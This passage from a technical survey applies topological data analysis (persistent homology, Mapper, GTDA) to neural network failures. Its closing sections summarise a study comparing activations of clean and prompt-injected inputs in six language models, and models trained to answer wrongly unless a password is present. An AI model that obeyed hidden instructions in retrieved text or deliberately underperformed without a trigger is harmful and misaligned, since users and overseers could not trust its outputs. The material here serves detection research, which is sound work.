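*Circular coordinates*, which de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009) describe in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, avoid relying on one cycle by giving every point an angle. The square A, B, C, D from the six-point example shows how this works:

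1. Choose a long H1 bar and a threshold at which its loop exists, such as 1.2.
2. Use cohomology to give each edge a whole number, so that the numbers add up to 1 around the loop and to 0 around every filled triangle. In the square, DA can have 1 and the other three sides 0.
3. Adjust the numbers to make the sum of their squares as small as possible without changing the total around the loop. Each side now has ¼.
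4. Start at A and add up the numbers along the edges. A, B, C and D get 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ of a turn, or 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

E and F are not connected to the square at this threshold, so their angles are arbitrary. *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024) describes the same problem with isolated points. A tester should remove such failures before plotting the angles against known factors.

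An angle still has no meaning until someone matches it to a factor. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, automate this step with a method called CIRCOL. The user supplies a list of candidate cyclic variables, and CIRCOL selects the smoothest ones that account for the detected loops. It also reports candidates that go around no loop and loops that no candidate accounts for. They tested it on synthetic data, molecular simulations and recordings of brain cells that track head direction. For failures, the list might include rotation angle, time of day and hue, but CIRCOL cannot find a factor that is not on the list.

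### Weekdays and months in language models

Researchers have studied a few circular structures in language models in detail. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, in calendar order. They found the circles without persistent homology, using a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, only a few at a time. They grouped similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from each group separately and plotted them. Colouring each point by the word that produced it revealed the calendar order.

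They then tested whether models use the circles. Given a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the representation of Monday to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has similar circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

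Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later narrowed this interpretation in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The two findings are compatible if the circle encodes which month the question names and a separate mechanism does the addition.

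Researchers also disagree about whether the space between days on the circle represents intermediate times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's representation towards the previous and next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

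A barcode can help distinguish these cases. Seven tight, evenly spaced clusters on a circle of radius 1 give an H1 bar from about 0.87 to 1.95 and six H0 bars that end at about 0.87. A densely filled ring also has a long H1 bar, but its finite H0 bars are all short. A tester who finds a loop should therefore check the H0 barcode before assuming that the failures vary continuously.

Matching a loop to a factor also does not prove that the factor causes the failures. If the loop corresponds to rotation angle, the tester can turn the images upright and check whether the network then handles them correctly.

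### Looking inside the gap

To tell a sampling gap from a region where the network succeeds, the tester needs new inputs from the empty part of the embedding. The tester can select inputs with suitable embeddings from unused data, or use a simulator or image editor to produce intermediate values of the factors, such as moderate brightness and moderate blur.

Recomputing the barcode with all the new inputs, both failures and successes, shows whether they lie in the gap. For example, adding one point at the centre of a ring of radius 1 lowers the scale at which the loop dies from 1.73 to 1. If the bar also shortens when the tester adds only the new failures, the original gap was at least partly due to sampling. If it shortens only when the successes are included, the gap is probably a region where the network succeeds.

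The number of new inputs needed to test the gap depends on how often the network fails around the loop. If the error rate there is 5%, the network would get all 30 of 30 new inputs right about 21% of the time even if the error rate in the gap were the same. It takes 59 correct answers in a row to bring that probability below 5%. One unusual failure inside a real pocket can also shorten the bar considerably, so the tester should compare error rates as well as barcodes.

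If a loop comes from a cyclic factor such as rotation, there may be no natural inputs in the middle of it. The average of a photograph at every angle is a blurred disc, and a network's failure on that disc is little evidence of how it handles rotation. Interpolated inputs may also have no correct answer, in which case they cannot count as successes or failures.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, filled in loops directly, though in regions where a classifier predicts a single label rather than in failure regions. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, stretched a mesh of interpolated images across it and checked the labels on the mesh. Where the label changed, they refined the mesh and moved the affected points back into the region. This filled all 6,000 loops from six ImageNet classifiers.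 As a control, they tested the procedure on a region they had built with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller.

For a failure set, the tester should record what the network does at each point without moving the points, because moving them can hide a pocket where the network behaves differently. The prediction stayed the same across the whole original surface for only 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier.

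### Why most pockets leave no loop

Suppose a network works at moderate brightness but fails on images that are too dark or too bright. Its failures form two clusters, one on each side of the region of success, which appear in H0. If the network needs both brightness and blur to be moderate, the failures can surround the region of success and form a loop. With three such factors, they form a hollow shell. The shell appears as a void in H2 but produces no long bar in H1, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point.

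In general, if success requires d factors to be moderate at once, the failures around it give a class in H(d−1). This follows from *Alexander duality*, a theorem that Lenzen and Renkin use. In d-dimensional space, each enclosed part of the space outside a complex corresponds to one independent class in H(d−1). A pocket of success that failures enclose on every side therefore gives a loop only if the failure region is two-dimensional. The dimension here is the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which may be much smaller than the length of the embedding vectors.

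Loops can still occur in regions with many dimensions. If only brightness and blur matter, the region of success is like a tunnel that runs through all the other dimensions, and a loop of failures around it cannot shrink to a point. A long H1 bar caused by a region of success therefore suggests that two factors, or two combinations of factors, determine whether the network succeeds.

A pocket that depends on 20 factors would appear in H19. A complete Vietoris–Rips computation would need groups of up to 21 points, and 1,000 failures contain about 10⁴³ groups of that size. There would also be too few failures to surround the pocket, since it would take more than 1,400 to have at least one within 45° of every direction from its centre. An H1 barcode without long bars therefore does not rule out pockets in a failure region. The 6,000 filled loops do not rule them out in the classifiers' regions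 either, because in more than two dimensions the surface that fills a loop can pass around a pocket.

Voids in H2 can also have cyclic explanations. If a network fails on an object from every viewing direction, the failures may form a sphere, with one void and no long-lived loop. If it fails at every combination of rotation angle and hue, the failures may form a torus, with two loops and one void.

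### Short loops in random data

Studies of adversarial inputs have not matched loops to factors in this way. Fay and colleagues count loops in the activations of attacked prompts but do not interpret the loops or compute H2. The hidden instructions in these prompts come from several safety benchmarks, so one could start by colouring the representative cycles by benchmark. A loop may also come from the network's own processing. Sun and colleagues suggest that a network may fold its representation to separate nearby examples with conflicting labels, although they add that a fold need not produce a loop.

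Many loops are meaningless, because randomly scattered points form loops too. Any four points that make a rough square give a short-lived loop, like the one in the six-point example, unless another point fills it first. Random scatter produces many of these small loops, so the number of loops mostly depends on how many points there are and how they are spaced.

*Maximally Persistent Cycles in Random Geometric Complexes* (Bobrowski, Kahle and Skraba, 2015) measures a bar's persistence as the ratio of its death to its birth. It shows that for n random points in a cube of fixed dimension, the largest ratio in H*k* grows in proportion to (log n / log log n)^(1/k). For loops, this expression rises only from about 3.6 to 5.3 as n goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In the rotation example, increasing the number of angles from 36 to 360 raises the ratio from about 10 to 99. Collecting more failures therefore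 helps to separate real loops from random ones.

This separation may be weaker in embeddings with thousands of dimensions. *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022) studies complexes built by joining pairs of points at random. Geometric graphs become similar to these if the dimension grows fast enough with the number of points, n. If a loop's persistence is the proportion of pairs joined at its death divided by the proportion joined at its birth, the largest persistence of any random loop grows roughly as √n, much faster than in any fixed dimension. High-dimensional noise can also hide real loops. Damrich and colleagues found that it delayed the loop's birth in the noisy circle described earlier. No single bar length therefore works as a cutoff for every failure set, and a tester needs to compare each loop with those in random data of the same size and dimension.

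## Organising inputs by prediction error

The gap between two failure clusters, like the hole in a loop of failures, may be a region where the network succeeds or one the tester has not sampled. The tester can tell which by keeping the successes in the data and treating each input's error as a height, so that failures form peaks and successes form valleys.

### Peaks of error on a neighbour graph

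To find the peaks, the tester builds a graph that joins every input, including those the network gets right, to its nearest neighbours. The tester then lowers a threshold t from the highest error to the lowest. The *superlevel set* at t contains the inputs with an error of at least t and the edges between them. These sets form a filtration, and *superlevel persistence* records the births and deaths of features in it. A component is born at a local peak, and when two components meet, the one with the lower peak dies. Because the threshold falls, a feature's persistence is its birth value minus its death value.

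Suppose five inputs P, Q, R, S and T lie in a row, each joined to the next, with errors of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7.

| Threshold | Input that enters | Groups | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | P | {P} | |
| 0.8 | R | {P} {R} | |
| 0.7 | T | {P} {R} {T} | |
| 0.4 | Q | {P, Q, R} {T} | R's peak, with persistence 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| 0.1 | S | {P, Q, R, S, T} | T's peak, with persistence 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

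T has a lower peak than R but a higher persistence. The error never drops below 0.4 between P and R, so they may be two parts of one failure region. Every path from T to either of them passes through S, which the network handles well. A tester using a fixed cutoff of 0.75 would miss T.

If the error can only be 0 or 1, all failures enter together, and the components are the groups of connected failures in Nguyen and Nguyen's graph. A graded error adds a hierarchy, but the persistence of each peak depends on the scale used to measure error. Suppose the errors above are 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the tester uses the loss −ln p instead, R's and T's peaks have the same persistence, because ln(0.6/0.2) = ln(0.9/0.3) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Groups still merge in the same order, because the loss rises whenever 1 − p does.

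If the graph stays the same and no prediction error changes by more than δ, no birth or death moves by more than δ. Changing the graph can have a much larger effect. With one extra edge between R and T, T would enter at 0.7 already joined to R, and its peak would have zero persistence. The tester should therefore try several numbers of neighbours when building the graph.

Persistence also doesn't show how many inputs a peak contains. A single mislabelled image with an error of 0.99, among neighbours with errors of 0.01, has a persistence of 0.98. Replacing each error with the average of itself and its neighbours' mean error would lower this image's error to 0.50 and leave a broad peak almost unchanged. Each disconnected piece of the graph also has a bar that never ends, even if the piece's highest error is 0.02, so the tester has to check a peak's height as well as its persistence.

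### Filtering tasks by reliability

*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, from October 2026, proposes a similar falling threshold for tasks instead of inputs. Each point stands for a task, each edge for a test that relates two tasks, and each higher-dimensional cell for a test of joint behaviour. Every cell has a score from 0 to 1, the median over several prompt wordings and random seeds. At threshold θ, the *capability complex* contains each cell that scores at least θ and whose faces all score at least θ.

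For example, a model might score 0.9 on each of three tasks, 0.8 on every pair and 0.3 on all three together. The complex would then have a loop that appears at 0.8 and is filled in at 0.3, which marks a failure to combine three skills that the model can combine in pairs. Using failure rate instead of reliability would lose this information. A joint task could enter the complex only after its parts, so a combination that the model fails despite handling each part would stay out until the threshold had fallen to the parts' low failure rates.

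The main theorem states that adding a cell creates or destroys a single feature, just as adding a simplex does. The number of cells does not determine the Betti numbers, so a model that masters more tasks does not necessarily have more or fewer holes. A model may also lose skills during training, and then the complexes from successive stages are not nested. The proposal handles this with *zigzag persistence*, which connects the complexes through their unions or intersections. These two choices can give different bars.

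The proposal is still untested on real models. It uses no external data or code, and its only computation is a four-stage example with a handful of tasks. Experiments still need to establish that the bars persist when prompts and thresholds change, that they differ from those of a random model of the scores, and that a change in homology coincides with better performance on a separate task.

### How Mapper builds a graph

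The published methods that organise real failures by error mostly use Mapper. Carlsson and colleagues describe it in six steps:

1. Choose one or more *filter functions*, each of which gives every input a number. For failure analysis, one of them is the prediction error.
2. Cut the range of each filter into N overlapping slices. If the values run from a to b and Δ = (b − a)/N, slice s runs from a + (s − 1 − p/2)Δ to a + (s + p/2)Δ, where p sets the overlap.
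3. Collect the inputs in each slice or, with several filters, in each combination of slices.
4. Cluster each collection separately, using the distances between embeddings.
5. Draw one node for each cluster.
6. Join two nodes with an edge if they share at least one input.

If errors range from 0 to 1 and are divided into five slices with p = 0.2, the slices run from 0 to 0.22, 0.18 to 0.42, 0.38 to 0.62, 0.58 to 0.82 and 0.78 to 1. An input with an error of 0.4 falls into both the second and third slices, so it links a node in one to a node in the other.

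Suppose a driving network fails in thick fog and on dark nights but copes with mild versions of both. In the low-error slices, the images may form a single cluster, since conditions there vary gradually. In each high-error slice, the fog images are far from the night images, so they form two separate clusters. The graph then looks like a Y, with successes in the stem and one kind of failure in each branch. A tester can open any node and look at its images, or use software to describe what they have in common.

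A superlevel set contains every input whose error is above a threshold, while a Mapper slice contains only inputs whose errors fall within a band. Failures with the same cause but different severity can therefore end up in different nodes, connected only through inputs that overlapping slices share. Mapper also works at a single resolution, which the analyst has to choose, and doesn't record the births and deaths of topological features.

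### Groups of misread digits

In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson and colleagues applied Mapper to a network that correctly classified 99.05% of the 10,000 clean MNIST test digits. They made a noisy copy of each image by flipping pixels at random at a rate of 25%, and accuracy on the copies fell to 40.45%. They pooled the 20,000 clean and noisy images and built five Mapper graphs, each from a different subset of 16,000, holding out the other 4,000 each time for testing.

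The distances came from 9,472 activations in the later layers of the network, rescaled to equal variance. There were four filters:

- the first principal component of the data;
- the probability that the network gave to the digit it predicted;
- the probability that it gave to the true digit, which served as the measure of error;
- the true digit itself.

A community-detection algorithm then grouped nearby nodes with similar error. The researchers counted a group as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and the network classified fewer than 99.05% of them correctly. This rule is lenient, because a group with 98% accuracy would count. Four of the graphs had 41 such groups and the fifth had 37. On average, the groups in a graph together contained 4,937 images, made up of about 62% of the noisy images in the training set and only about ten clean ones.

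Three of the groups consisted of noisy fives, which the network tended to read as 8. To find out why, the researchers compared each group with a group of fives that the network read well, and picked out the five units in a late layer that differed most. They then computed *saliency maps*, which show the pixels that most affect a unit. For one of the units that seemed to detect fives, the map was blank for 61% of the images in one group, 84% in another and 92% in the third. Other units responded to shapes typical of an 8, and their maps often highlighted noise that closed the open loops of a written 5. This noise plausibly helped make the fives look like eights to the network, but the researchers didn't test this by removing it.

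They also used the groups to correct the network. They trained a classifier to recognise each group, and when a new image matched one, they replaced the network's answer with the group's true digit. The best version of this *correction layer* used linear support vector machines, which separate groups with flat boundaries.

| Test images | Network alone | With naive Bayes | With logistic regression | With linear support vector machines |
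|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images, clean and noisy | 69.40% | 73.33% | 75.45% | 75.83% |
| 10,000 newly corrupted images | 41.14% | 48.34% | 59.57% | 60.47% |

The correction layer caught few clean images, which made up only 0.32% of those its best version caught. Carlsson and colleagues also report using the method on a model that predicts temperatures in electric arc furnaces, where it found groups of predictions that were consistently too high or too low by nearly 100°C. They give no accuracy figures for the corrected model.

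The figures above are from the 2018 version. Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues (2020) published a later version, *Fibers of Failure*, in the journal *Algorithms*, with Pär Jönsson as a fourth author.

### What the groups owe to the labels

Using the true digit as a filter guarantees that every group contains only one digit. The researchers chose this filter because the correction layer needs a single answer for each group. But if the network makes enough errors on all ten digits, Mapper has to return at least ten groups, whatever the activations look like. Only the further division into about four groups per digit could reflect something the network does.

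The two probability filters may also explain part of that division, since they separate images by how badly and how confidently the network misclassified them. The network still gave the right answer substantial probability in one of the three groups of fives, but almost none in the other two. The groups could be milder and more severe forms of the same failure. The study doesn't report a run without the true-digit filter, which would show how many groups still contain mostly one digit.

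The gain from 41.14% to 60.47% was measured on newly corrupted images, which are the same 10,000 handwritten digits with fresh noise, so the correction layer had already been trained on most or all of the handwriting. The held-out images are a stricter test. Their overall gain was 6.43 percentage points, but about half of them are clean and had almost no room to improve, so the gain on the noisy half was roughly 13 points, compared with 19 on the newly corrupted set. Reuse of the same digits could explain the difference.

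Training the network directly on noisy images would probably work much better. Small convolutional networks can usually learn to classify digits with this kind of noise at well above 60% accuracy, because the digits remain legible. The correction layer already requires labelled noisy images, so a developer who can use it has the data to retrain the network. The study reports neither this baseline nor a simpler control in which a linear classifier with the same inputs learns the ten digits directly, without Mapper groups. The accuracy gain therefore shows that the network's errors are predictable, but not that the 41 groups are the right way to divide them. A correction layer may still be useful to someone who cannot change the network.

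### Splitting by many predictions at once

Ordinary Mapper becomes impractical with many filters. A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities for each input, and ten slices for each probability would make ten billion combinations, nearly all of them empty. *Topological structure of complex predictions* replaces the fixed slices with recursive splitting, in a method called GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis). It starts from a neighbour graph and the predicted probabilities:

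1. Average each input's probabilities with those of its neighbours several times, and rescale each class's values to run from 0 to 1.
2. In each connected piece of the graph, find the class whose probability varies most.
3. Cut that range in half, extend one half slightly so that the two overlap, and find the connected pieces within each half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each piece has at most K inputs or its probabilities hardly vary.
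5. Merge any piece of five or fewer inputs into a neighbour with similar predictions. Draw each piece as a node, and join nodes that share an input.
6. Add a few edges to connect small groups of nodes that are still isolated.

The result is a *Reeb network*, named after the Reeb graph, which shrinks each connected set of points with the same function value to a single point.

GTDA splits the data by prediction instead of error, so it can include inputs without labels. It then estimates errors by spreading the known training labels along the edges of its graph for 10 or 20 steps. The estimated error of an input is one minus the share of its predicted label among the labels that reach it. If the neural network predicts "gas pump" for an image, but 80% of the labels that reach it are "cassette player" and 20% are "gas pump", its estimated error is 0.8. These estimates could also serve as the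 heights in superlevel persistence when the true labels are missing.

In one test, the researchers used 1,000 noisy points on a rolled-up sheet, divided into three classes along its length. A small network learned the classes from 10% of the labels. GTDA's error estimates had an AUC of 0.95, which means a randomly chosen error had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen correct prediction 95% of the time. The model's own uncertainty, one minus the probability of its prediction, had an AUC of 0.87. This example suits the method because points close together on the sheet usually belong to the same class. The researchers also left out an obvious control, spreading labels over the original neighbour graph, so the gain may come from the spreading and not from the Reeb network. They acknowledge that other methods can produce similar estimates, but argue that theirs has the advantage of producing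 a map that people can inspect.

Chest X-rays are a harder test. The labels in one public dataset came from an automated search of doctors' reports, and experts had checked 810 of the test images. They found that the label "normal" or "abnormal" was wrong for 222 of them. GTDA flagged 265 images as probably mislabelled, and 138 of them were, while a random choice of 265 would have included about 73. GTDA's AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a method based on the model's confidence. Looking for wrong labels is a useful first step with a failure set, because a wrong label can make a correct prediction look like a failure.

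The seven "cassette player" images described earlier are also mislabelled, as they are photographs of cars. The researchers found them by browsing images along a branch of the Reeb network that mostly contained gas pumps. They suggest that the photographs came from car advertisements that mentioned a cassette player. In each of the 26 training runs where not all seven images met the detection criteria, at least four did. In one model's network, none of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of seven met the same criteria. These results show that the pattern is stable and unusual, but the researchers already knew about the images when they ran the checks, so they did not measure how often a tester would notice such a pattern unprompted.

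The method also scales to large datasets:

| Data | Inputs | Filters | GTDA running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | 13,394 | 10 | 7 seconds |
| Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 16 | 26 seconds |
| All of ImageNet, two models compared | 1,331,167 | 2,000 | 7.2 hours |

These times exclude making predictions and building the neighbour graph. The ImageNet run compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the newer ResNet-50, using both models' predictions as filters. Both recognised screwdrivers with a clearly visible handle and tip, but AlexNet often failed when the photograph showed only part of the tool or had a more complicated background. Combining two models' predictions in one graph can thus show which kinds of failure a newer model has fixed.

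### When annotators disagree about what counts as an error

Mapper can also show that failures do not form separate groups. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) applied it to RoBERTa-Large, a language model they had trained to detect offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the official label. The researchers split the test tweets by how much the labellers agreed and built Mapper graphs from the model's final-layer vectors. They used six filters, one at a time, including the first principal component and vector length, but not the prediction error.

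They called a connected component of the graph pure if at least 90% of its tweets had the same label, and applied the same criterion to the model's predictions. The table gives averages over the six filters.

| Annotators who agreed | Model accuracy | Components with pure labels | Components with pure predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
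| 3 of 5 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |

In a component where the model always gives the same answer, any tweet with the other label counts as an error. Most components of disputed tweets therefore mix errors with correct answers. Using the error as a filter would separate them, but the separation would come from the annotators' votes and not from any difference that the model represents. When the vote is three to two, replacing one annotator could reverse the label, so it is doubtful whether a mismatch should be called an error.

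Rair and colleagues see the pure predictions as evidence that the model imposes confident decisions on whole regions of ambiguous text. But some of this purity is expected, because the classifier computes its answer from the same vectors that Mapper clusters. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, also discarded about 26% of the disputed tweets as noise when used with the two filters most closely aligned with the classes. These probably included many tweets near the boundary between the classes, where predictions are most mixed.

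The result was weaker in smaller models. On disputed tweets, only 59% of BERT-Base's components and 63% of DistilBERT's had pure predictions. Prediction purity was still higher than label purity in every model.

### How settings create and remove features

A serious objection to all these graphs is that they may depend more on the analyst's settings than on the data. For the disputed tweets, for example, the share of components with pure labels was 42.5% when the filter was the first principal component, but 15.4% when it was the length of the vector.

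Clustering is one source of the problem. K-means and similar methods return a fixed number of clusters, which is almost certain to be wrong for some slices. For example, an algorithm set to two clusters cannot separate failures caused by fog, night and rain if they form three clusters in one slice. Vejdemo-Johansson (2025), in *k-means considered harmful*, found such methods in tutorials and example code for open-source Mapper software.

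Too many clusters can create false loops. Suppose one kind of failure fills two neighbouring slices, and the algorithm splits each slice in half, but in different directions. If the overlap contains inputs from every combination of halves, each node in one slice connects to both nodes in the other. The four nodes form a loop, although the correct graph would have two nodes and one edge. An analyst might then look for a cyclic factor that doesn't exist.

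Vejdemo-Johansson also cites a 2024 result that any graph can be the Mapper graph of any large enough dataset if the analyst picks a suitable filter. The dataset needs as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined, so 1,000 inputs could produce any graph with 1,000 edges and no isolated nodes. Choosing the prediction error as the filter in advance removes much of this freedom, though the analyst still chooses the slices and the clustering.

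The recommended remedy is to let the number of clusters vary from slice to slice. The original Mapper method does this with single linkage and a version of the gap rule, which looks for a gap in the histogram of merger distances. An analyst can also use silhouette scores to choose the number in each slice, or use DBSCAN, but must then decide what to do with the points DBSCAN labels as noise. None of the three main studies above fixes the number of clusters. *Fibres of Failure* uses single linkage with the histogram rule, GTDA uses connected components, and the tweet study uses HDBSCAN.

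The graphs still depend on how the inputs are sliced. Rair and colleagues tried between 10 and 90 slices, with overlaps from 10% to 90%. Using few slices merged distinct regions, and using many fragmented the graph. Overlaps of 10% or 20% also fragmented it, while overlaps above 50% added many spurious edges. They chose 40 slices and 30% overlap after looking at the graphs. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for exploration, but it lets an analyst pick the graph that best fits a theory.

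Slices of equal width work especially poorly for prediction error because classifiers' probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, so most inputs fall into the first and last slices and the middle ones are almost empty. If no input falls in an overlap between slices, the graph breaks there, even if inputs on either side are close neighbours. Slices with equal numbers of inputs reduce this problem. GTDA has a similar effect because it keeps splitting only the pieces that are still large. On the Amazon product data, its researchers found the same confusion between routers and other networking products with size limits K from 100 to 200 and overlaps from 0.5% to 1.5%. But GTDA has eight parameters, and its researchers describe selecting them automatically as an open problem.

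Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019), in *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, offer a way to compare settings without judging by eye. They start from a measure for ordinary clustering, which works as follows:

1. Draw two samples from the same source and cluster each one.
2. Extend both clusterings to all the points, by giving each point the label of its nearest neighbour in the sample.
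3. Match the labels of the two clusterings as well as possible, and compute the fraction of points on which they still disagree.

If the clusterings disagree on 16 of 200 points, the distance between them is 0.08. The instability is the average distance over many pairs of samples. Belchí and colleagues extend this to whole Mapper graphs and recommend settings at a local minimum of instability. In their experiments, high instability tended to occur where the structure of the graph was changing.

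Low instability doesn't guarantee a correct graph. With one slice and one cluster, Mapper always returns a single node, which is perfectly stable but useless. An analyst therefore needs to look for a minimum in instability among settings fine enough to show separate failures.

Other remedies change how the graph is built. *Multiscale Mapper* uses a hierarchy of slicings instead of a single one, and records which features persist across them. Belchí and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to apply its stability results to a single ordinary graph. A statistical method by Carrière, Michel and Oudot gives confidence regions for loops and branches, assuming that the data come from a smooth surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A third approach covers the data with balls around selected points instead of slicing them. The tester can then colour each ball by its average error, although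 a ball can contain both failures and successes.

Finding the same number of failure groups in several graphs is weak evidence that the groups are stable. Four of the five graphs in *Fibres of Failure* had 41 groups, but any two of their training sets shared about three-quarters of their images, and the study doesn't report whether the same images stayed together. A tester can check whether failures stay together by rerunning Mapper with different slices and overlaps and matching the groups by their members. For example, if a group of 60 failures has 55 in common with a group of 65 from another run, they share 55 of their 70 distinct members, or about 79%. A group that keeps a high percentage of shared members across many settings is a better candidate for inspection than one that appears in a single graph.

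## Comparing the shapes of failing and successful inputs

Mapper puts failures and successes into one graph. A tester can instead compute barcodes for each group separately and check whether the groups differ in shape. If the failures are more spread out than the successes, or break into more pieces, the network probably represents the two groups differently.

### The two-sample design

A single barcode from each group can't settle the matter, because two samples from the same source also give different barcodes. The tester therefore uses many subsamples:

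1. Match the failures with a comparison set of successes.
2. Draw the same number of subsamples from each group, all of the same size.
3. Compute a barcode for each subsample and reduce it to a barcode summary.
4. Compare the two sets of summaries, either one statistic at a time or by training a classifier to tell them apart.

A tester might draw 50 subsamples of 300 from 1,000 failures and another 50 from 1,000 successes. If the mean H0 death lies between 4.1 and 4.3 for the failures and between 3.2 and 3.4 for the successes, neighbouring failures are typically farther apart than neighbouring successes. Researchers have applied this design, or a similar one, to attacked prompts, fine-tuned models, unfamiliar images and difficult tables. None of these studies compares a set of failures with a matched set of successes.

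### Attacked prompts in six language models

Fay and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared clean prompts with attacked ones. Their data set has more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a retrieved text. In the attacked examples, the text also contains a hidden instruction. For each of six language models and five layers, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 attacked ones. They then computed H0 and H1 from the last-token activations, using Euclidean distance.

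The researchers reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. Thirty-five are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities: H0 deaths, H1 births, H1 deaths, H1 lengths and the ratio of birth to death in H1. The other six are the number of bars, total persistence and persistent entropy in each dimension. Many of these statistics are strongly correlated, and dropping correlated ones left four to nine per layer for Mistral 7B. A logistic regression trained on 70% of the summaries labelled all the others correctly for every model and layer.

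The table shows how attacked prompts differed from clean ones.

| Model | Parameters | Later H0 deaths | Fewer loops | Longer-lived loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Yes | Yes, except at layer 32 | Yes |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtral | 8 × 7 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, except at layer 32 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
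| Llama 3 | 70 billion | Yes | No consistent direction | Yes |

The differences also varied in size. In Mistral 7B, attacked subsamples had an average of 119 to 166 fewer loops from layer 8 onwards, but only about four fewer at layer 1. In Phi-3-mini, they had 117 fewer at layer 24 and 136 more at layer 32. Fay and colleagues call the overall pattern *topological compression*. They mean that the structure is simpler, although the attacked prompts lie farther apart than the clean ones.

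The researchers also tested two models they had trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password. The classifier again made no mistakes, but the pattern was less consistent. Without the password, Llama 3 8B had fewer loops at all five layers, and they formed later. In Mistral 7B, the loops formed earlier without the password from layer 16 onwards. A low mean H0 death was associated with the wrong-answer mode at every layer but the first, which is the opposite of the pattern for hidden instructions. The prompts without the password come closer to a failure set, because the models were trained to answer them wrongly. However, all the failures have the same artificial cause, and the presence of the password could itself change the activations.

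### What the perfect accuracy means

Fay and colleagues compare the barcode classifier, which labels subsamples of thousands of prompts, with linear methods that label one prompt at a time. One of these, linear discriminant analysis, finds the direction in activation space that best separates two groups. The table gives the accuracies for Mistral 7B.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis, one prompt | Logistic regression, one prompt | Barcode classifier, one subsample |
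|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fay and colleagues conclude that barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But averaging over thousands of prompts makes clean and attacked subsamples much easier to tell apart. Suppose the distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour averages 10.0 for clean prompts and 10.2 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. A classifier that used this distance would label single prompts correctly only 52% of the time. If the distances are independent, the average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation of about 2/√4,096 ≈ 0.03, so the same difference would separate subsamples with 99.9% accuracy.

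Linear discriminant analysis is better for detecting attacks because it needs only one prompt and is almost always right. The barcode classifier was already perfect at layers 16 and 32 with subsamples of 100, but using it would still require 100 prompts that were all clean or all attacked. Fay and colleagues value the barcode classifier mainly for finding which statistics differ between the groups.

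The subsamples also overlap, because 64 subsamples of 4,096 prompts require 262,144 draws per group, over four times the size of the whole data set. If the researchers drew each subsample independently, roughly 95% or more of the prompts in a typical test subsample also appeared in the training subsamples. Overlap alone can't explain the perfect accuracy, because two random halves of one data set would differ too little for a classifier to separate them perfectly. But the result only shows that these two collections of prompts differ, and attacks from another source might not fit the pattern.

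A small test with attacks from a public competition gave mixed results. At layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the attacked prompts had 4 loops and the clean ones had 12. The median H0 death was higher for the attacked prompts (58.9 against 56.1), but the mean was lower (51.7 against 55.4), which the researchers attribute to a few points that merged at very small distances. The attacked cloud had only 50 H0 bars and the clean one had 64, so the attacked cloud had fewer distinct points, which could partly explain why it had fewer loops.

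### Spread, content and refusals

Later H0 deaths and longer-lived loops may reflect spread alone, because stretching a cloud evenly lengthens all its bars without changing its shape. Stretching does not change the number of loops, so the drop in their number is better evidence of a different shape, but it is the least consistent part of the pattern.

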